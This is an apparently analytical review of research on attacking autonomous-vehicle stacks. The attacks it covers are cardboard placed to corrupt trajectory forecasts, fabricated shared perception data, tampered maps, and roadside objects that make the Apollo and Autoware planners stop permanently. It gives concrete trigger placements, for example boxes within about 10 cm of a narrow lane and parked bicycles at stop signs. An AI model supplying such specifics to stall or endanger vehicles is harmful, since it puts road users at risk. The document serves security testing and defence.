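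In tests on the 100 recorded scenes, with three simulated objects per scene and up to 2,000 queries to the driving software, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%. This is the share of forecasts in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the path the ego vehicle had planned, not a count of crashes. The parked car never moves, so the danger comes from the ego vehicle's reaction.

The evidence on that reaction is weaker. With 100 queries, more than half of 400 planned paths changed enough to count as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. A plan counted as braking if it deviated by more than 2 m along the road. If a plan covers three seconds, slowing down at less than 0.5 m/s² is enough to fall 2 m behind, so "sudden braking" may include very gentle slowing. Trying placements at random and keeping the best caused only 12% fewer of these changes, which suggests that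 a crude search achieves much of the effect.

Lou, Zhu and colleagues also tested the attack on a road. They parked a Tesla Model 3 and placed two A3-sized sheets of cardboard beside it, each mounted on a tripod. They chose the placement based on a drive at 5 km/h, then drove a lidar-equipped test car past the scene. They counted a trial as a success if the planned path changed by more than a metre on average.

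| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Parked car on the left, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Parked car on the right, 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Parked car on the right, 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Cardboard at random places, either side | 0 of 5 |
| Cardboard moved by 0.1 m | 3 of 5 |
| Cardboard moved by 0.3 m | 1 of 5 |
| Cardboard turned by up to 30° | 5 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further left | 2 of 5 |
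| Test car 1 m further right | 3 of 5 |

The attack therefore works with real cardboard and a real lidar, but the cardboard must be placed to within about 0.1 m. The detector divides space into cells about that wide, and its input changes if the cardboard moves into another cell, so a gust of wind could spoil the attack.

Lou, Zhu and colleagues recorded the sensor data during the drive and fed them to the driving software afterwards, so the trials do not show the test car braking in response to a false forecast. At 10 km/h, a real emergency stop would also have taken less than a metre. On a faster road, the same false forecast would be more dangerous, but the ego vehicle would pass through the attack point more quickly. Lou, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades after that point and that a vehicle that has braked may then continue driving.

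### Making the false movement last

A longer-lasting attack has to corrupt several forecasts in a row. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) work backwards from the attack point through five successive moments, calculating for each the error in the latest position that would most damage the forecast. Together, these errors give a sequence of false positions. They then use particle swarm optimization to search for object placements that reproduce the sequence, comparing the distances between positions, the headings and the overall shape of the path.

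Yu and colleagues compared this method with the earlier attack on 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same driving software. The share of scenes with crossing paths rose from 42% with the earlier attack to 64% with the new one, and the average change in the ego vehicle's plan rose from 1.2 m to 2.4 m. Over the last four time steps, the average share of crossing paths was 53%, against 26% for the earlier attack. When the ego vehicle was up to a metre from the attack point, the new attack still brought the forecast closer to the vehicle's planned path than it was without an attack. The earlier attack failed by this measure at an offset of only 0.1 m.

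The last result fits poorly with the road trials, where the earlier attack still succeeded in five of ten runs with the test car a metre off its line. However, the road trials counted changes in the plan, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the distance between the forecast and the original plan. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each of the 50 scenes counts for two percentage points, and the new attack's success rate ranged from 44% to 68% when Yu and colleagues changed only the number of candidates in the swarm. When they used the placements against AgentFormer without recomputing them for that model, the rate was 26%, slightly below the earlier attack's 28%. They report no road test.

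An attacker may not need objects if the ego vehicle accepts perception data from other vehicles. In *collaborative perception*, vehicles send each other sensor data or intermediate results so that each can detect road users hidden from its own sensors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) considers an attacker who controls one of these vehicles. The attacker simulates what a lidar would measure if a neighbouring car were slightly closer to the ego vehicle's lane, and converts the result into the format in which the vehicles share data. The attacker also amplifies the false data to help them outweigh the correct data from other vehicles.

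The attack shifts the detected position of a neighbouring car by at most 0.5 m in each of three consecutive frames, so that the tracker infers a sideways movement and the predictor forecasts a lane change. The attacker needs a copy of the perception model, but not of the ego vehicle's tracker, predictor or planner. In 25% to 50% of the recorded cases, the neighbouring car's predicted path came dangerously close to the ego vehicle.

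Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The ego vehicle braked needlessly in 9 of 12 cases. In another 10 cases, a car really was approaching, and the attack shifted it away from the ego vehicle, which raised the risk of a collision in 4 of them. The samples are small, but this is stronger evidence than crossing paths in recorded scenes.

### Altered maps

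A map appeared to make prediction more robust against a vehicle driven along a misleading path, but it also gives an attacker another input to corrupt. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can change the map on the server from which the vehicle downloads it, while the road users' positions stay correct.

Four trajectory predictors were attacked on nuScenes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as a 100 by 100 pixel image, in which the attacker may change every pixel slightly or flip up to 50 pixels. PGP and LaPred receive the lanes as lists of coordinates, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 1 m. A shift of 1 m is large for a change meant to go unnoticed, since a vehicle that also detects lane markings with its cameras could detect the mismatch.

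The attacks raised each model's prediction error, averaged over white-box and black-box attacks, by between 29% (LaPred's ADE) and 110% (PGP's FDE). White-box attacks alone did more damage, raising PGP's FDE by 131%, from 1.55 m to 3.58 m. The score counts only the best of ten forecasts for each road user, so even the closest forecast ended more than twice as far from the true position as it did without the attack. In one scene, Trajectron++ no longer forecast a car's left turn correctly. In another, PGP forecast a lane change by a car that stayed in its lane.

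Zheng and colleagues did not connect the predictors to a planner, so they did not measure how often a vehicle would brake or swerve. An image filter that removes small specks cut the increase in error for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer to below 5%. Smoothing the lane coordinates helped the other two predictors less. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for larger, smoother changes, but the study did not test this.

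Some newer systems build the map from camera images as they drive. According to *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), this lets a vehicle operate where a stored map is missing, out of date or wrong. Building the map from images also lets an attacker interfere with it from the roadside, without access to a server.

In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that networks that construct maps online tend to draw both sides of a road alike. They tested MapTR and VectorMapNet on 100 scenes in which one road edge turns away while the other runs straight, such as forks and merges. Without any interference, MapTR drew 31 of these scenes as symmetric and VectorMapNet drew 60.

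The attack strengthens this tendency. The attacker shines a flashlight at the vehicle's cameras or puts up a printed patch to disturb their view of the point where the road edge turns away. The network then draws that edge as straight, like the opposite one, and leaves the turn out of the map. A variant makes the mapped edge turn too early, so the planned path may cut across the real kerb.

In tests on nuScenes, missing turns made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable. Early turns led to planned paths that hit a real road edge. Lou, Xu and colleagues give a figure of 27% for such paths, but describe it in one place as the increase and in another as the resulting rate. They also reproduced false symmetric maps with a test car in five real scenes. In one scene, a flashlight at the calculated position removed the turn from the map, while one at a random roadside position only slightly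 distorted the map.

The interference has to affect the right part of the road, and interfering at a single point may not be enough. *TwinIR* (2026) reports that single-point attacks can fail because a second, undisturbed road edge preserves the original geometry, so it coordinates interference at two points.

The attacks by Lou, Xu and colleagues lowered average precision, a standard measure of map accuracy, by at most 9.9%. An engineer who checked only that score could easily have missed that the vehicle could no longer make many of its turns.

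### Good detection scores, failed plans

The same mismatch exists between object detection and planning. An *adversarial perception error* is a perception output that scores well on standard quality metrics yet makes the planner fail. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding such errors. The method alters the detector's output directly, so it tests the planner and tracker but does not show how an attacker would produce the errors on a road.

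Let y be the true sequence of scenes during a drive and ŷ the sequence that the detector reports. A score m(ŷ, y) measures the quality of perception and equals 1 if every detection is perfect. The ego vehicle drives according to ŷ, which produces a run τ, and a function r(τ) is negative if the run breaks a driving rule, for example by ending in a collision. The task is to

maximise α such that some run has m(ŷ, y) > α and r(τ) < 0.

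The search looks for the highest perception score at which the planner still breaks the rule. It can't check every possible ŷ, so the score of any failure it finds is only a lower bound on that maximum.

Sadeghi and colleagues start from large errors and shrink them, because small random errors around a perfect scene would rarely cause a failure. They first delete one car from the detector's output for the whole drive. If the ego vehicle then crashes, they use binary search on the start of the gap in detections, and then on its end, to find a short gap that still causes the crash. They then put some of the missing detections back with small errors in position and orientation, keeping a change if the score improves and the ego vehicle still crashes.

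The experiments tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. One planner calculates an optimal path, and the other follows a lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The ego vehicle kept replanning, while the other cars followed fixed paths. A simple tracker deleted a car only after one second without a detection.

The system had already coped with ordinary errors. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small network, called a perception error model, to imitate the mistakes that the detector BEVFusion makes on nuScenes. They then tuned the driving system until 100 random samples from this model in each scenario caused no collision, a result still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The search nevertheless found failures in all five scenarios. The table gives the results when it maximised the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately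 it describes them:

| Scenario | Missed detections, first stage | Score, first stage | Missed detections, second stage | Mean position error, second stage | Score, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 0.79 | 148 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 0.94 | 67 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 | 0.89 | 22 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 70 | 0.95 | 27 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
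| Left turn | 48 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn across oncoming traffic, the ego vehicle crashed after a single missed detection among 390. The other 389 detections had average errors of 6 cm in position and about 2° in orientation. Most of the failures the search found scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's scores on real recordings.

A crash can depend on a few moments, but a detection score averages over a whole drive and so hides when errors occur. The search found errors that cluster when the ego vehicle is close to another car. Some of these errors shift that car's bounding box step by step in one direction, which makes the tracker register a false movement, much as the cardboard does.

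Car-following was the simplest scenario and the hardest to attack. To make the ego vehicle hit the car ahead, the search had to remove 31% of all detections, and the score fell to 0.81. Car-following may therefore tolerate perception errors well, but Sadeghi and colleagues note that their second stage does not always improve on the first, so a better search might do more damage.

### How likely such errors are

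Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether the failures were too rare to matter by adding random changes of increasing size to the errors they had found. The share of runs that ended in failure dropped quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Each failure is therefore isolated among equally good perception outputs that the planner handles safely.

Yet the perception error model rated the sequences as quite likely, between the 95th and 99th percentile of the values for real detector errors. Both findings can be true. If p(e) is the probability density of an error sequence e, and F is the set of sequences that score well but cause a failure, the probability of such a failure is

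P = ∫ p(e) de, taken over all e in F.

P can be tiny even when the density is high at a particular failure, if F occupies very little space. But F may also consist of many small, separate regions that add up to a considerable probability. Sadeghi and colleagues concede that they can't show that the total probability exceeds a given safety limit, but reply that nobody can show it stays below the limit either, because neither F nor the integral can be calculated in practice. They add that random sampling depends on the error model being right, while a search can find a failure even if the failure's estimated probability is wrong.

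This reply is a convincing argument against relying on random tests alone, but weaker evidence of a threat from attackers. An attacker does not have to wait for a rare error to happen by chance, but an isolated error is hard to cause on purpose because a slightly different one would not disrupt the plan. The cardboard attack lost most of its effect with a displacement of 0.3 m, and nobody has shown that objects or light could reproduce a long sequence of errors as exact as the one in the left turn.

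A more realistic error model makes the likelihood estimate more credible. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) object in *EMPERROR* that earlier models treat each road user separately and leave out detections of objects that don't exist. Their model uses the whole scene and the map, and can reproduce duplicate boxes for one car or a row of parked cars whose orientations are all wrong in a similar way. For each scene, it learns a range of error patterns that a given detector might produce, each described by a set of numbers. An attack adjusts these numbers, within one, two or three standard deviations of their average, to bring the planned path closer to another road user.

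Hanselmann and colleagues applied this to three camera-based detectors and to a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers. The collision rates, in per cent of nuScenes scenes, were as follows:

| Detector imitated | Real detector | Error model, no attack | Attack, 1 standard deviation | Attack, 2 | Attack, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
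| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The largest relative increase was 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%. For DETR3D, Hanselmann and colleagues found that the errors behind the successful attacks were no worse than those of the real detector. In some scenes, the planner accelerated or braked sharply in stationary traffic.

The attack found no collision in about 94% of scenes, even with up to five attempts per scene and up to 100 adjustments per attempt. The test was open-loop, so a collision means that a three-second plan overlapped another road user's recorded movement. The planner was simple and already collided in more than 3% of scenes when it used the real detectors. Still, the result shows that errors of ordinary size can nearly double a planner's failures when they occur in certain combinations.

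Recent work on end-to-end planners also suggests that good detection does not guarantee a safe plan, even when perception is not under attack. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined collisions by four such planners and found that 71% to 85% involved objects the system had detected, while 10.6% to 20.7% involved undetected objects. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined two planners in simulated encounters with a dangerous road user. DiffusionDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive detected threats best when they came from the side, but it still crashed in half of those runs.

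The 2026 paper concludes that planning is the bottleneck, but its definition of detection leaves some doubt. A threat counted as detected if the system found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. Detection was usually much better, at around 90% within 15 m, but given the left-turn result, a single missed detection at the wrong moment can't be ruled out as the cause of a crash.

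## Harmless objects that make a planner stop

A planner can fail even when all its inputs are correct, unlike in the attacks in the last two sections, which give it false inputs such as a misleading forecast, a displaced box or a wrong map. Wan and colleagues gave the planners of Apollo and Autoware the exact type, size and position of every object in simulated scenes, and the planners still stopped for objects lying beside an empty lane.

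Harmless objects can cause semantic denial of service, in which an over-cautious decision by the planner keeps the vehicle from completing its trip or seriously delays it. Wan and colleagues include emergency stops, permanent stops and abandoned manoeuvres. The result can be dangerous as well as annoying, for example if the vehicle brakes hard on a motorway exit ramp or blocks the driveway of a fire station.

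### An empty lane that counts as blocked

Apollo 5.0 checks at each point along the road whether the lane has enough room for the vehicle. It first takes the lane's left and right edges as the limits of the available space. If a stationary object stands near one edge and its 0.4 m buffer reaches into the lane, Apollo moves the limit on that side inwards to the end of the buffer. If the remaining space is narrower than the vehicle, which is 2.11 m wide by default, Apollo treats the lane as blocked.

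Let W be the width of the lane, b the buffer, and g₁ and g₂ the gaps between the lane edges and the nearest object on each side. As long as both gaps are smaller than the buffer, the remaining width is

R = W − (b − g₁) − (b − g₂).

Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 m. With a cardboard box right at each edge of such a lane, R = 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 m. That is 21 cm less than the vehicle needs, so it stops, although nothing is in its lane. On a single-lane road, it stays there until someone moves a box.

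The attack on Apollo needs a narrow lane and two carefully placed boxes. A single box leaves 2.3 m, which is enough to pass. With two boxes, the gaps g₁ and g₂ must add up to less than 21 cm, so each box has to stand within about 10 cm of the lane. Objects outside the lane cannot trigger the flaw if the lane is wider than 2.91 m. In Apollo 6.0, the boxes can be up to 5 m apart along the road instead of directly opposite each other, which makes their placement look less deliberate.

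Autoware was much easier to stop. The version that Wan and colleagues tested considers a set of parallel paths and rejects any that would bring the vehicle's side within 1.2 m of an object up to 35 m ahead. If it rejects all of them, the vehicle stops. Two objects, one on each side, can therefore block a road up to 4.35 m wide. Each object can stand more than 80 cm outside the edge of a 2.7 m lane, or about 40 cm outside the edge of a 3.5 m lane, and the vehicle will still stop.

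A person driving the same 2.11 m wide vehicle between Apollo's two boxes would have about 30 cm to spare on each side, so it would be sensible to slow down but not to wait indefinitely for the boxes to move.

### Testing for unnecessary stops

Wan and colleagues found these flaws with a fuzzer called PlanFuzz. A fuzzer runs other software on many altered inputs and looks for failures. Most fuzzers look for software crashes, and most tests of driving systems look for collisions, both of which are easy to recognise. An unnecessary stop is harder to recognise because the same stop might be correct in a slightly different scene.

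PlanFuzz uses *planning invariants* to tell the difference. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner must keep as long as the objects meet the conditions. The invariant for lane following is

if C(x) is true for every object x in the scene, the planner does not stop.

The condition C(x) depends on the type of object:

- A static object meets it if every point of its outline lies outside the lanes that the vehicle plans to use.
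- Another vehicle meets it by following the ego vehicle at a safe distance and no faster than it, or by keeping to a different lane.
- A pedestrian meets it by staying off the road and not heading towards it.

Wan and colleagues derived the conditions from driving norms, including the California driver handbook. They wrote invariants for eight situations: following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lanes, using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, parking, and crossing intersections with traffic lights, with stop signs, or with neither.

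Some of these conditions are debatable. A pedestrian who stands still beside a crosswalk meets the condition, yet in many places drivers have to give way to someone waiting to cross. Stopping for that person is right, and the fault is that the vehicle never moves on. Wan and colleagues report that PlanFuzz produced no false positives, meaning that every reported stop broke an invariant. Someone who disputes the invariant could still consider the stop a good decision.

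To generate scenes that meet the conditions, PlanFuzz places objects at random within 80 m of the vehicle, then corrects any that break a condition. If a new box lands in the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest position off the road. If a later change pushes a roadside box into the lane, PlanFuzz moves it across to the other side, which preserves the direction of the change and keeps the scenes varied. It then gives cars and pedestrians speeds and paths that obey traffic rules.

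Random changes alone would make for a slow search, because the planner's output rarely shows whether a change helped. Apollo keeps driving whether two boxes leave 2.5 m or 2.2 m, although the second arrangement is much closer to causing a stop. PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the code came to the stop decision. Before the search, it analyses the source code to find all the comparisons that influence this decision. During the search, it computes

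V = Σ aᵢdᵢ + c Σ aⱼdⱼ.

The first sum covers comparisons that directly control whether the code reaches the stop decision. The second covers those that influence it only through the data they change, and the constant c gives them less weight. The factor a is the number of steps in the code between the comparison and the stop decision. The factor d equals 1 if the code never reached the comparison, and otherwise

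d = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × Δ / Δₘₐₓ,

where n₁ and n₂ count how often the code took the branch towards the stop and the branch away from it, Δ is the difference between the two numbers compared, and Δₘₐₓ is the largest such difference so far. (For comparisons in the second sum, PlanFuzz cannot tell which branch leads towards the stop, so it simply tries to make the difference small.)

In the example with the boxes, the planner's decision depends on how the remaining width compares with 2.11 m. A width of 2.5 m exceeds this threshold by 0.39 m, and a width of 2.2 m exceeds it by 0.09 m. If 0.39 m is the largest difference so far, narrowing the width from 2.5 m to 2.2 m lowers d from 1 to 0.23. PlanFuzz counts this as progress even though the vehicle is still driving. It keeps the scenes with the lowest V, swaps objects between them and modifies them again. A run ends when the planner violates the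 invariant or after 100 rounds without improvement.

Before running PlanFuzz, a developer has to mark the places in the code where the planner decides to stop, which took one member of the team less than an hour. PlanFuzz outputs example scenes but not the full range of positions in which an object triggers the flaw, so the developer has to work out that range from the code, as in the calculation for Apollo's boxes.

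### Nine flaws in two driving systems

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0, starting from 28,789 moments in simulated drives. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware, and confirmed that the Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Autoware's test drives covered only lane following, so its lower count is not evidence that it is the better planner.

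| Situation | Software | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Lane following | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Lane following | Autoware | Cars in both neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
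| Stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Lane change | Apollo | Car following in the same lane | Lane change abandoned |
| Passing a stationary vehicle | Apollo | Object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stationary vehicle | Apollo | Boxes beside the road | Permanent stop |

In lane following, Autoware also applies its 1.2 m margin to the predicted paths of moving vehicles. Two attackers can overtake the ego vehicle, one on each side, so that their cars appear ahead of it at the same moment. Autoware then rejects every path and brakes sharply, although both cars stay in their lanes. The two drivers must time this well, and the effect ends when their cars have moved on.

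At intersections, the simplest trigger is a person standing near the crosswalk. Apollo stops if a stationary pedestrian is within a fixed distance of the vehicle's driving line, and that distance is large enough to include people off the road.

Apollo checks whether a walking pedestrian is approaching the vehicle by taking the inner product of the pedestrian's velocity and the vector from the pedestrian to the vehicle. If the result is positive, the vehicle stops. Suppose a woman has just crossed at a crosswalk and is now 20 m ahead of the vehicle and 4 m to the right of its path. She walks back along the pavement towards the vehicle at 1 m/s while drifting away from the road at 0.2 m/s. The inner product is 1 × 20 − 0.2 × 4 = 19.2, so the vehicle stops even though she is leaving the road. She will soon have passed, but an attacker could time her turn to make the vehicle brake as hard as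 it can. Apollo also treats moving objects of unknown type as pedestrians. Wan and colleagues suggest that several small remote-controlled rovers, taking turns, could keep a vehicle at a crosswalk permanently.

The stop-sign flaw comes from the US rule that whoever arrives first goes first. Apollo keeps a list of vehicles and bicycles that reached the intersection before it, and waits until they have left. A bicycle is added to the list if it is within 5 m of the centre of a lane that leads to a stop sign. Even motorway lanes are only about 3.6 m wide, so the 5 m includes bicycles parked on the pavement, which never leave. Apollo limits how long it waits, but only when a single vehicle or bicycle remains on the list, so two parked bicycles are enough to stop it permanently.

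When Apollo plans a lane change, it ignores other vehicles only if they are more than 2.5 m from the centre of the target lane. If the lanes are 3.55 m wide, a 2.11 m wide car in the middle of the neighbouring lane has its near side 3.55 − 1.055 = 2.495 m from that centre. Apollo therefore treats an ordinary car behind it, in its own lane, as if it were in the target lane. In 3.6 m lanes, an attacker has to drive about 5 cm off centre, towards the target lane, which nobody would notice. By following within 8 m, the attacker can prevent every lane change, and can keep following if the ego vehicle takes a new route.

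The last two flaws concern a vehicle that has stopped on a single-lane road, such as a lorry being unloaded. Apollo can use the oncoming lane to pass the lorry, but first checks whether it is part of a queue, because passing a traffic jam that way would be unsafe. If there is an object in front of the lorry, Apollo treats the lorry as queued behind it and keeps waiting instead of passing. The object can be a cardboard box off the road, provided that the lorry also sticks out over the edge of the road and the two overlap sideways.

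Apollo also checks whether an object hides too much of the oncoming lane. The code scans the area ahead with imaginary beams 20 m long and measures the angle each object covers, but it doesn't reset its measurements between objects. With two boxes, it measures from the edge of its field of view to the first box, so Apollo treats its view as blocked and stays behind the lorry. A comment by Apollo's developers describes a separate check for each object, so this is almost certainly a programming mistake.

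### What the parts of the search contribute

Wan and colleagues tested how much each part of PlanFuzz matters by removing the parts in turn and running each version ten times, for up to 24 hours. The full tool took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. The average rose to 208 seconds when random sampling replaced the measure V, and to 165 seconds without the step that makes objects obey the conditions. Both reduced versions still found all nine flaws, while an existing fuzzer with neither part found none.

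The guidance helps most where several objects have to be in the right place. For Apollo's two roadside boxes, the full tool took 165 seconds and random sampling took 1,278. The tool found the programming mistake within a second or two, with or without the guidance. Removing V caused a statistically significant slowdown for seven of the nine flaws, and removing the conditions caused one for eight.

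These tests favour PlanFuzz because they used only starting scenes from which it had already found a flaw. A developer would also hardly mind waiting three and a half minutes instead of 46 seconds. I think the invariants are the more valuable contribution, because a developer can use them with any search method and needs them to tell an unnecessary stop from a sensible one.

### From test cases to a stopped vehicle

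Because PlanFuzz tests the planner in isolation, Wan and colleagues took one flaw from each group and ran the complete driving software in LGSVL, a driving simulator, more than ten times per flaw. On an empty road with boxes on both sides, the Autoware vehicle stopped about 10 m in front of the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Two parked bicycles kept the Apollo vehicle at the stop line of an empty intersection.

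In the lane-change test, the Apollo vehicle had to move left to make a turn, but it stayed in its lane because of the car behind it and missed the turn. The only difference in the comparison run was that the car behind drove slightly further to the right in the same lane, and the Apollo vehicle changed lanes successfully.

The only evidence from a real vehicle concerns Autoware's lane-following flaw. Wan and colleagues marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a Lincoln MKZ with a roof-mounted lidar along the lane. They then ran the recorded data through Autoware's detection, tracking and planning software. In every frame, the software detected both objects and the planner returned a stop decision.

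A person drove the car for safety reasons, and the planner never controlled it, although a press statement from UC Irvine (2022), where most of the team worked, describes a course set up "to test the reactions of driverless cars". The planner's lack of control matters less here than in most open-loop tests, because a box stays where it is when the vehicle brakes, whereas a false forecast may disappear. In simulation, the vehicle did not start again after it had stopped.

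Nobody repeated the experiment with Apollo, where it would be harder. For Apollo, the boxes have to stand within about 10 cm of the lane, and a lidar detector can easily misplace an object by that much. The planner might then treat the lane as blocked one moment and free the next. Autoware's margin is wide enough that such errors don't affect the attack.

### Why a smaller buffer may cause collisions

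Only the missing reset in Apollo's visibility check looks like a programming mistake. The other eight flaws are parameters and rules that work as intended but are too cautious. The buffers around static objects in Apollo and Autoware are too large, as is Autoware's margin around moving vehicles. The remaining five flaws are rules that wrongly predict what other road users are about to do, such as whether a following car is entering the target lane, a lorry is part of a queue, or a bicycle is waiting for its turn.

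Smaller buffers would prevent some of these stalls but make collisions more likely. To let a 2.11 m wide vehicle through a 2.7 m lane with a box at each edge, Apollo's buffer would have to shrink from 0.4 m to less than 0.3 m. The buffer allows for uncertainty in the positions of the boxes and the vehicle. Suppose the detector places a box 20 cm too far from the lane, and the vehicle drifts 15 cm toward it from the planned path. A 40 cm buffer covers the combined error of 35 cm, but with a 29 cm buffer the vehicle hits the box. If the object is actually a person's leg or a parked motorcycle, a collision is much worse than a stall.

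Safety margins therefore protect against some attacks but make others possible. The 40 cm buffer that compensates for a displaced bounding box also lets an attacker block an empty lane with two pieces of rubbish. The buffer will be too large if developers tune it only against perception errors, and too small if they consider only stalls. Wan and colleagues warn that the existing values may already have been carefully tuned for safety, so any change could undo that tuning.

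Relaxing the rules about intentions can also make the vehicle less safe. Apollo could ignore parked bicycles at stop signs, but it would have to know which bicycles are parked. If perception misses a rider who has stopped with one foot on the ground, the vehicle may pull out in front of someone who had priority. Waiting longer before moving off would be safer but would add delay. The lane-change rule could use the actual edge of the target lane instead of a fixed 2.5 m, so that Apollo no longer reacts to cars in the middle of their own lanes. But a car that is about to pull out also starts from its own lane, so the planner would rely more on the forecast, which an attacker can falsify by driving a misleading path.

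Qi Alfred Chen, a member of the team, says in the statement from UC Irvine that it is understandable for manufacturers to err toward stopping, because companies such as Uber and Tesla have lost money and reputation over fatal collisions. Chen adds that a vehicle cannot distinguish an object left on purpose from one left by accident. The flaws would therefore cause unnecessary stops even without an attacker, and driverless taxis on public roads had already become stuck near traffic cones before PlanFuzz. An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing where the vehicle stops and repeating the stop as often as they like.

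### Buffers that depend on speed

Wan and colleagues propose that the planner adjust its buffer to the vehicle's speed. A vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 0.5 m from 2 m/s, so at the lower speed it can pass much closer to an object and still react if something moves. People drive this way when they creep through a narrow gap.

Suppose the buffer were 0.2 m plus 0.02 m for every metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s the buffer would be 0.4 m, the same as Apollo's, and the vehicle would need a gap of 2.91 m. At 2 m/s the buffer would be 0.24 m and the gap 2.59 m, so the vehicle could pass the two boxes in the 2.7 m lane. An attacker could still make the vehicle drive very slowly, but could no longer stop it permanently.

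Part of the difficulty is deciding which speed to use. If the planner uses the current speed, it finds the lane blocked at 10 m/s and brakes. Below about 4.7 m/s, the buffer is small enough for the lane to count as free, so the vehicle accelerates and the lane becomes blocked again. To avoid this, the planner has to choose the path and the speed at the obstacle together, or keep the smaller buffer once it has decided to pass. Driving slowly also reduces only some of the risks. It gives the vehicle more time to react to a pedestrian who steps out, but it doesn't correct a constant error in the detected position of a box. Wan and colleagues add that the right buffer depends on vehicle size and road conditions, and leave the design to future work.

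Baidu had explored similar ideas before PlanFuzz appeared. *Lane boundary and vehicle speed based nudge decision* (Zhu, 2022), a patent application filed in 2020, describes a method that computes the space available for steering around an obstacle from the widths of the lane and the vehicle. The method reduces this space at higher speeds and in bends, and increases it where the edge of the lane is not a physical barrier. If the result exceeds a threshold, the vehicle looks for a path around the obstacle. *Parallel obstacle buffer system for path planning* (Zhu, 2023), a second patent from 2020, describes a method that draws several boundaries around each obstacle, with buffers between a minimum and a maximum, and plans paths for them. Patents do not show what a company's vehicles do, and the flaw with the fixed buffer was still in Apollo 6.0.

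Wan and colleagues also suggest that a vehicle could learn to recognise suspicious arrangements, such as objects on both sides of a narrow lane. Roadworks and rubbish collection days produce the same arrangement, so an alarm alone would be of little use, and the vehicle would still need a safe way to drive on.

### Whether newer planners still stop

Wan and colleagues do not report that either project fixed the flaws, but Autoware's newer planner handles margins differently. Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* describes a soft margin, which the planner reduces when space is short, and a hard margin, which it always keeps. In the example values for cars, the soft margin is up to 0.3 m and the hard margin is 0.2 m, or 0.7 m if the car is parked, because someone might open a door.

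With these values, a 2.11 m vehicle in the middle of a 2.7 m lane has 0.295 m on each side, more than the hard margin of 0.2 m. The module would let it pass two stationary cars at the edges of the lane without inserting a stop. If the module classified the same cars as parked, the hard margin of 0.7 m would prevent this. The module inserts a stop only if the vehicle might be able to drive around the object, for instance by using another lane. Otherwise the module does nothing, and a separate function handles stopping for obstacles. Whether the vehicle gets stuck then depends on that function's settings.

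This is a clear improvement on a fixed 1.2 m, but Autoware Foundation does not present it as a response to PlanFuzz, and other cautious rules remain. For example, the module treats any pedestrian or bicycle within a hard-coded 2 m of a crosswalk as crossing the road, and never steers around it. A bicycle parked beside a crosswalk could trigger this rule, much as one triggered Apollo's rule at the stop sign, though the documentation doesn't establish that the vehicle would stop for it.

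Autoware Foundation's *obstacle cruise planner* lists several conditions that must hold before the vehicle adapts its speed to a moving road user outside its path. One is that the road user's most likely predicted path collides with the ego vehicle's trajectory, so two cars driving along the neighbouring lanes should no longer be enough to affect its speed. This again makes the planner rely more on prediction, since a false forecast of a lane change would meet that condition.

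Studies of later Apollo versions have not settled whether its flaws remain. Like PlanFuzz, *Decictor* (2024) changes a scene in ways that should not affect the vehicle. It then checks whether Apollo 7.0 still takes the best path, and found that Apollo sometimes chose a worse one, a milder failure than a permanent stop. *Decictor* is also more careful than PlanFuzz about what counts as an error. It separately counts the cases that all its authors agreed were clearly non-optimal, and concedes that no automatic rule can guarantee that a change is irrelevant to the vehicle, a limitation that also applies to PlanFuzz's invariants.

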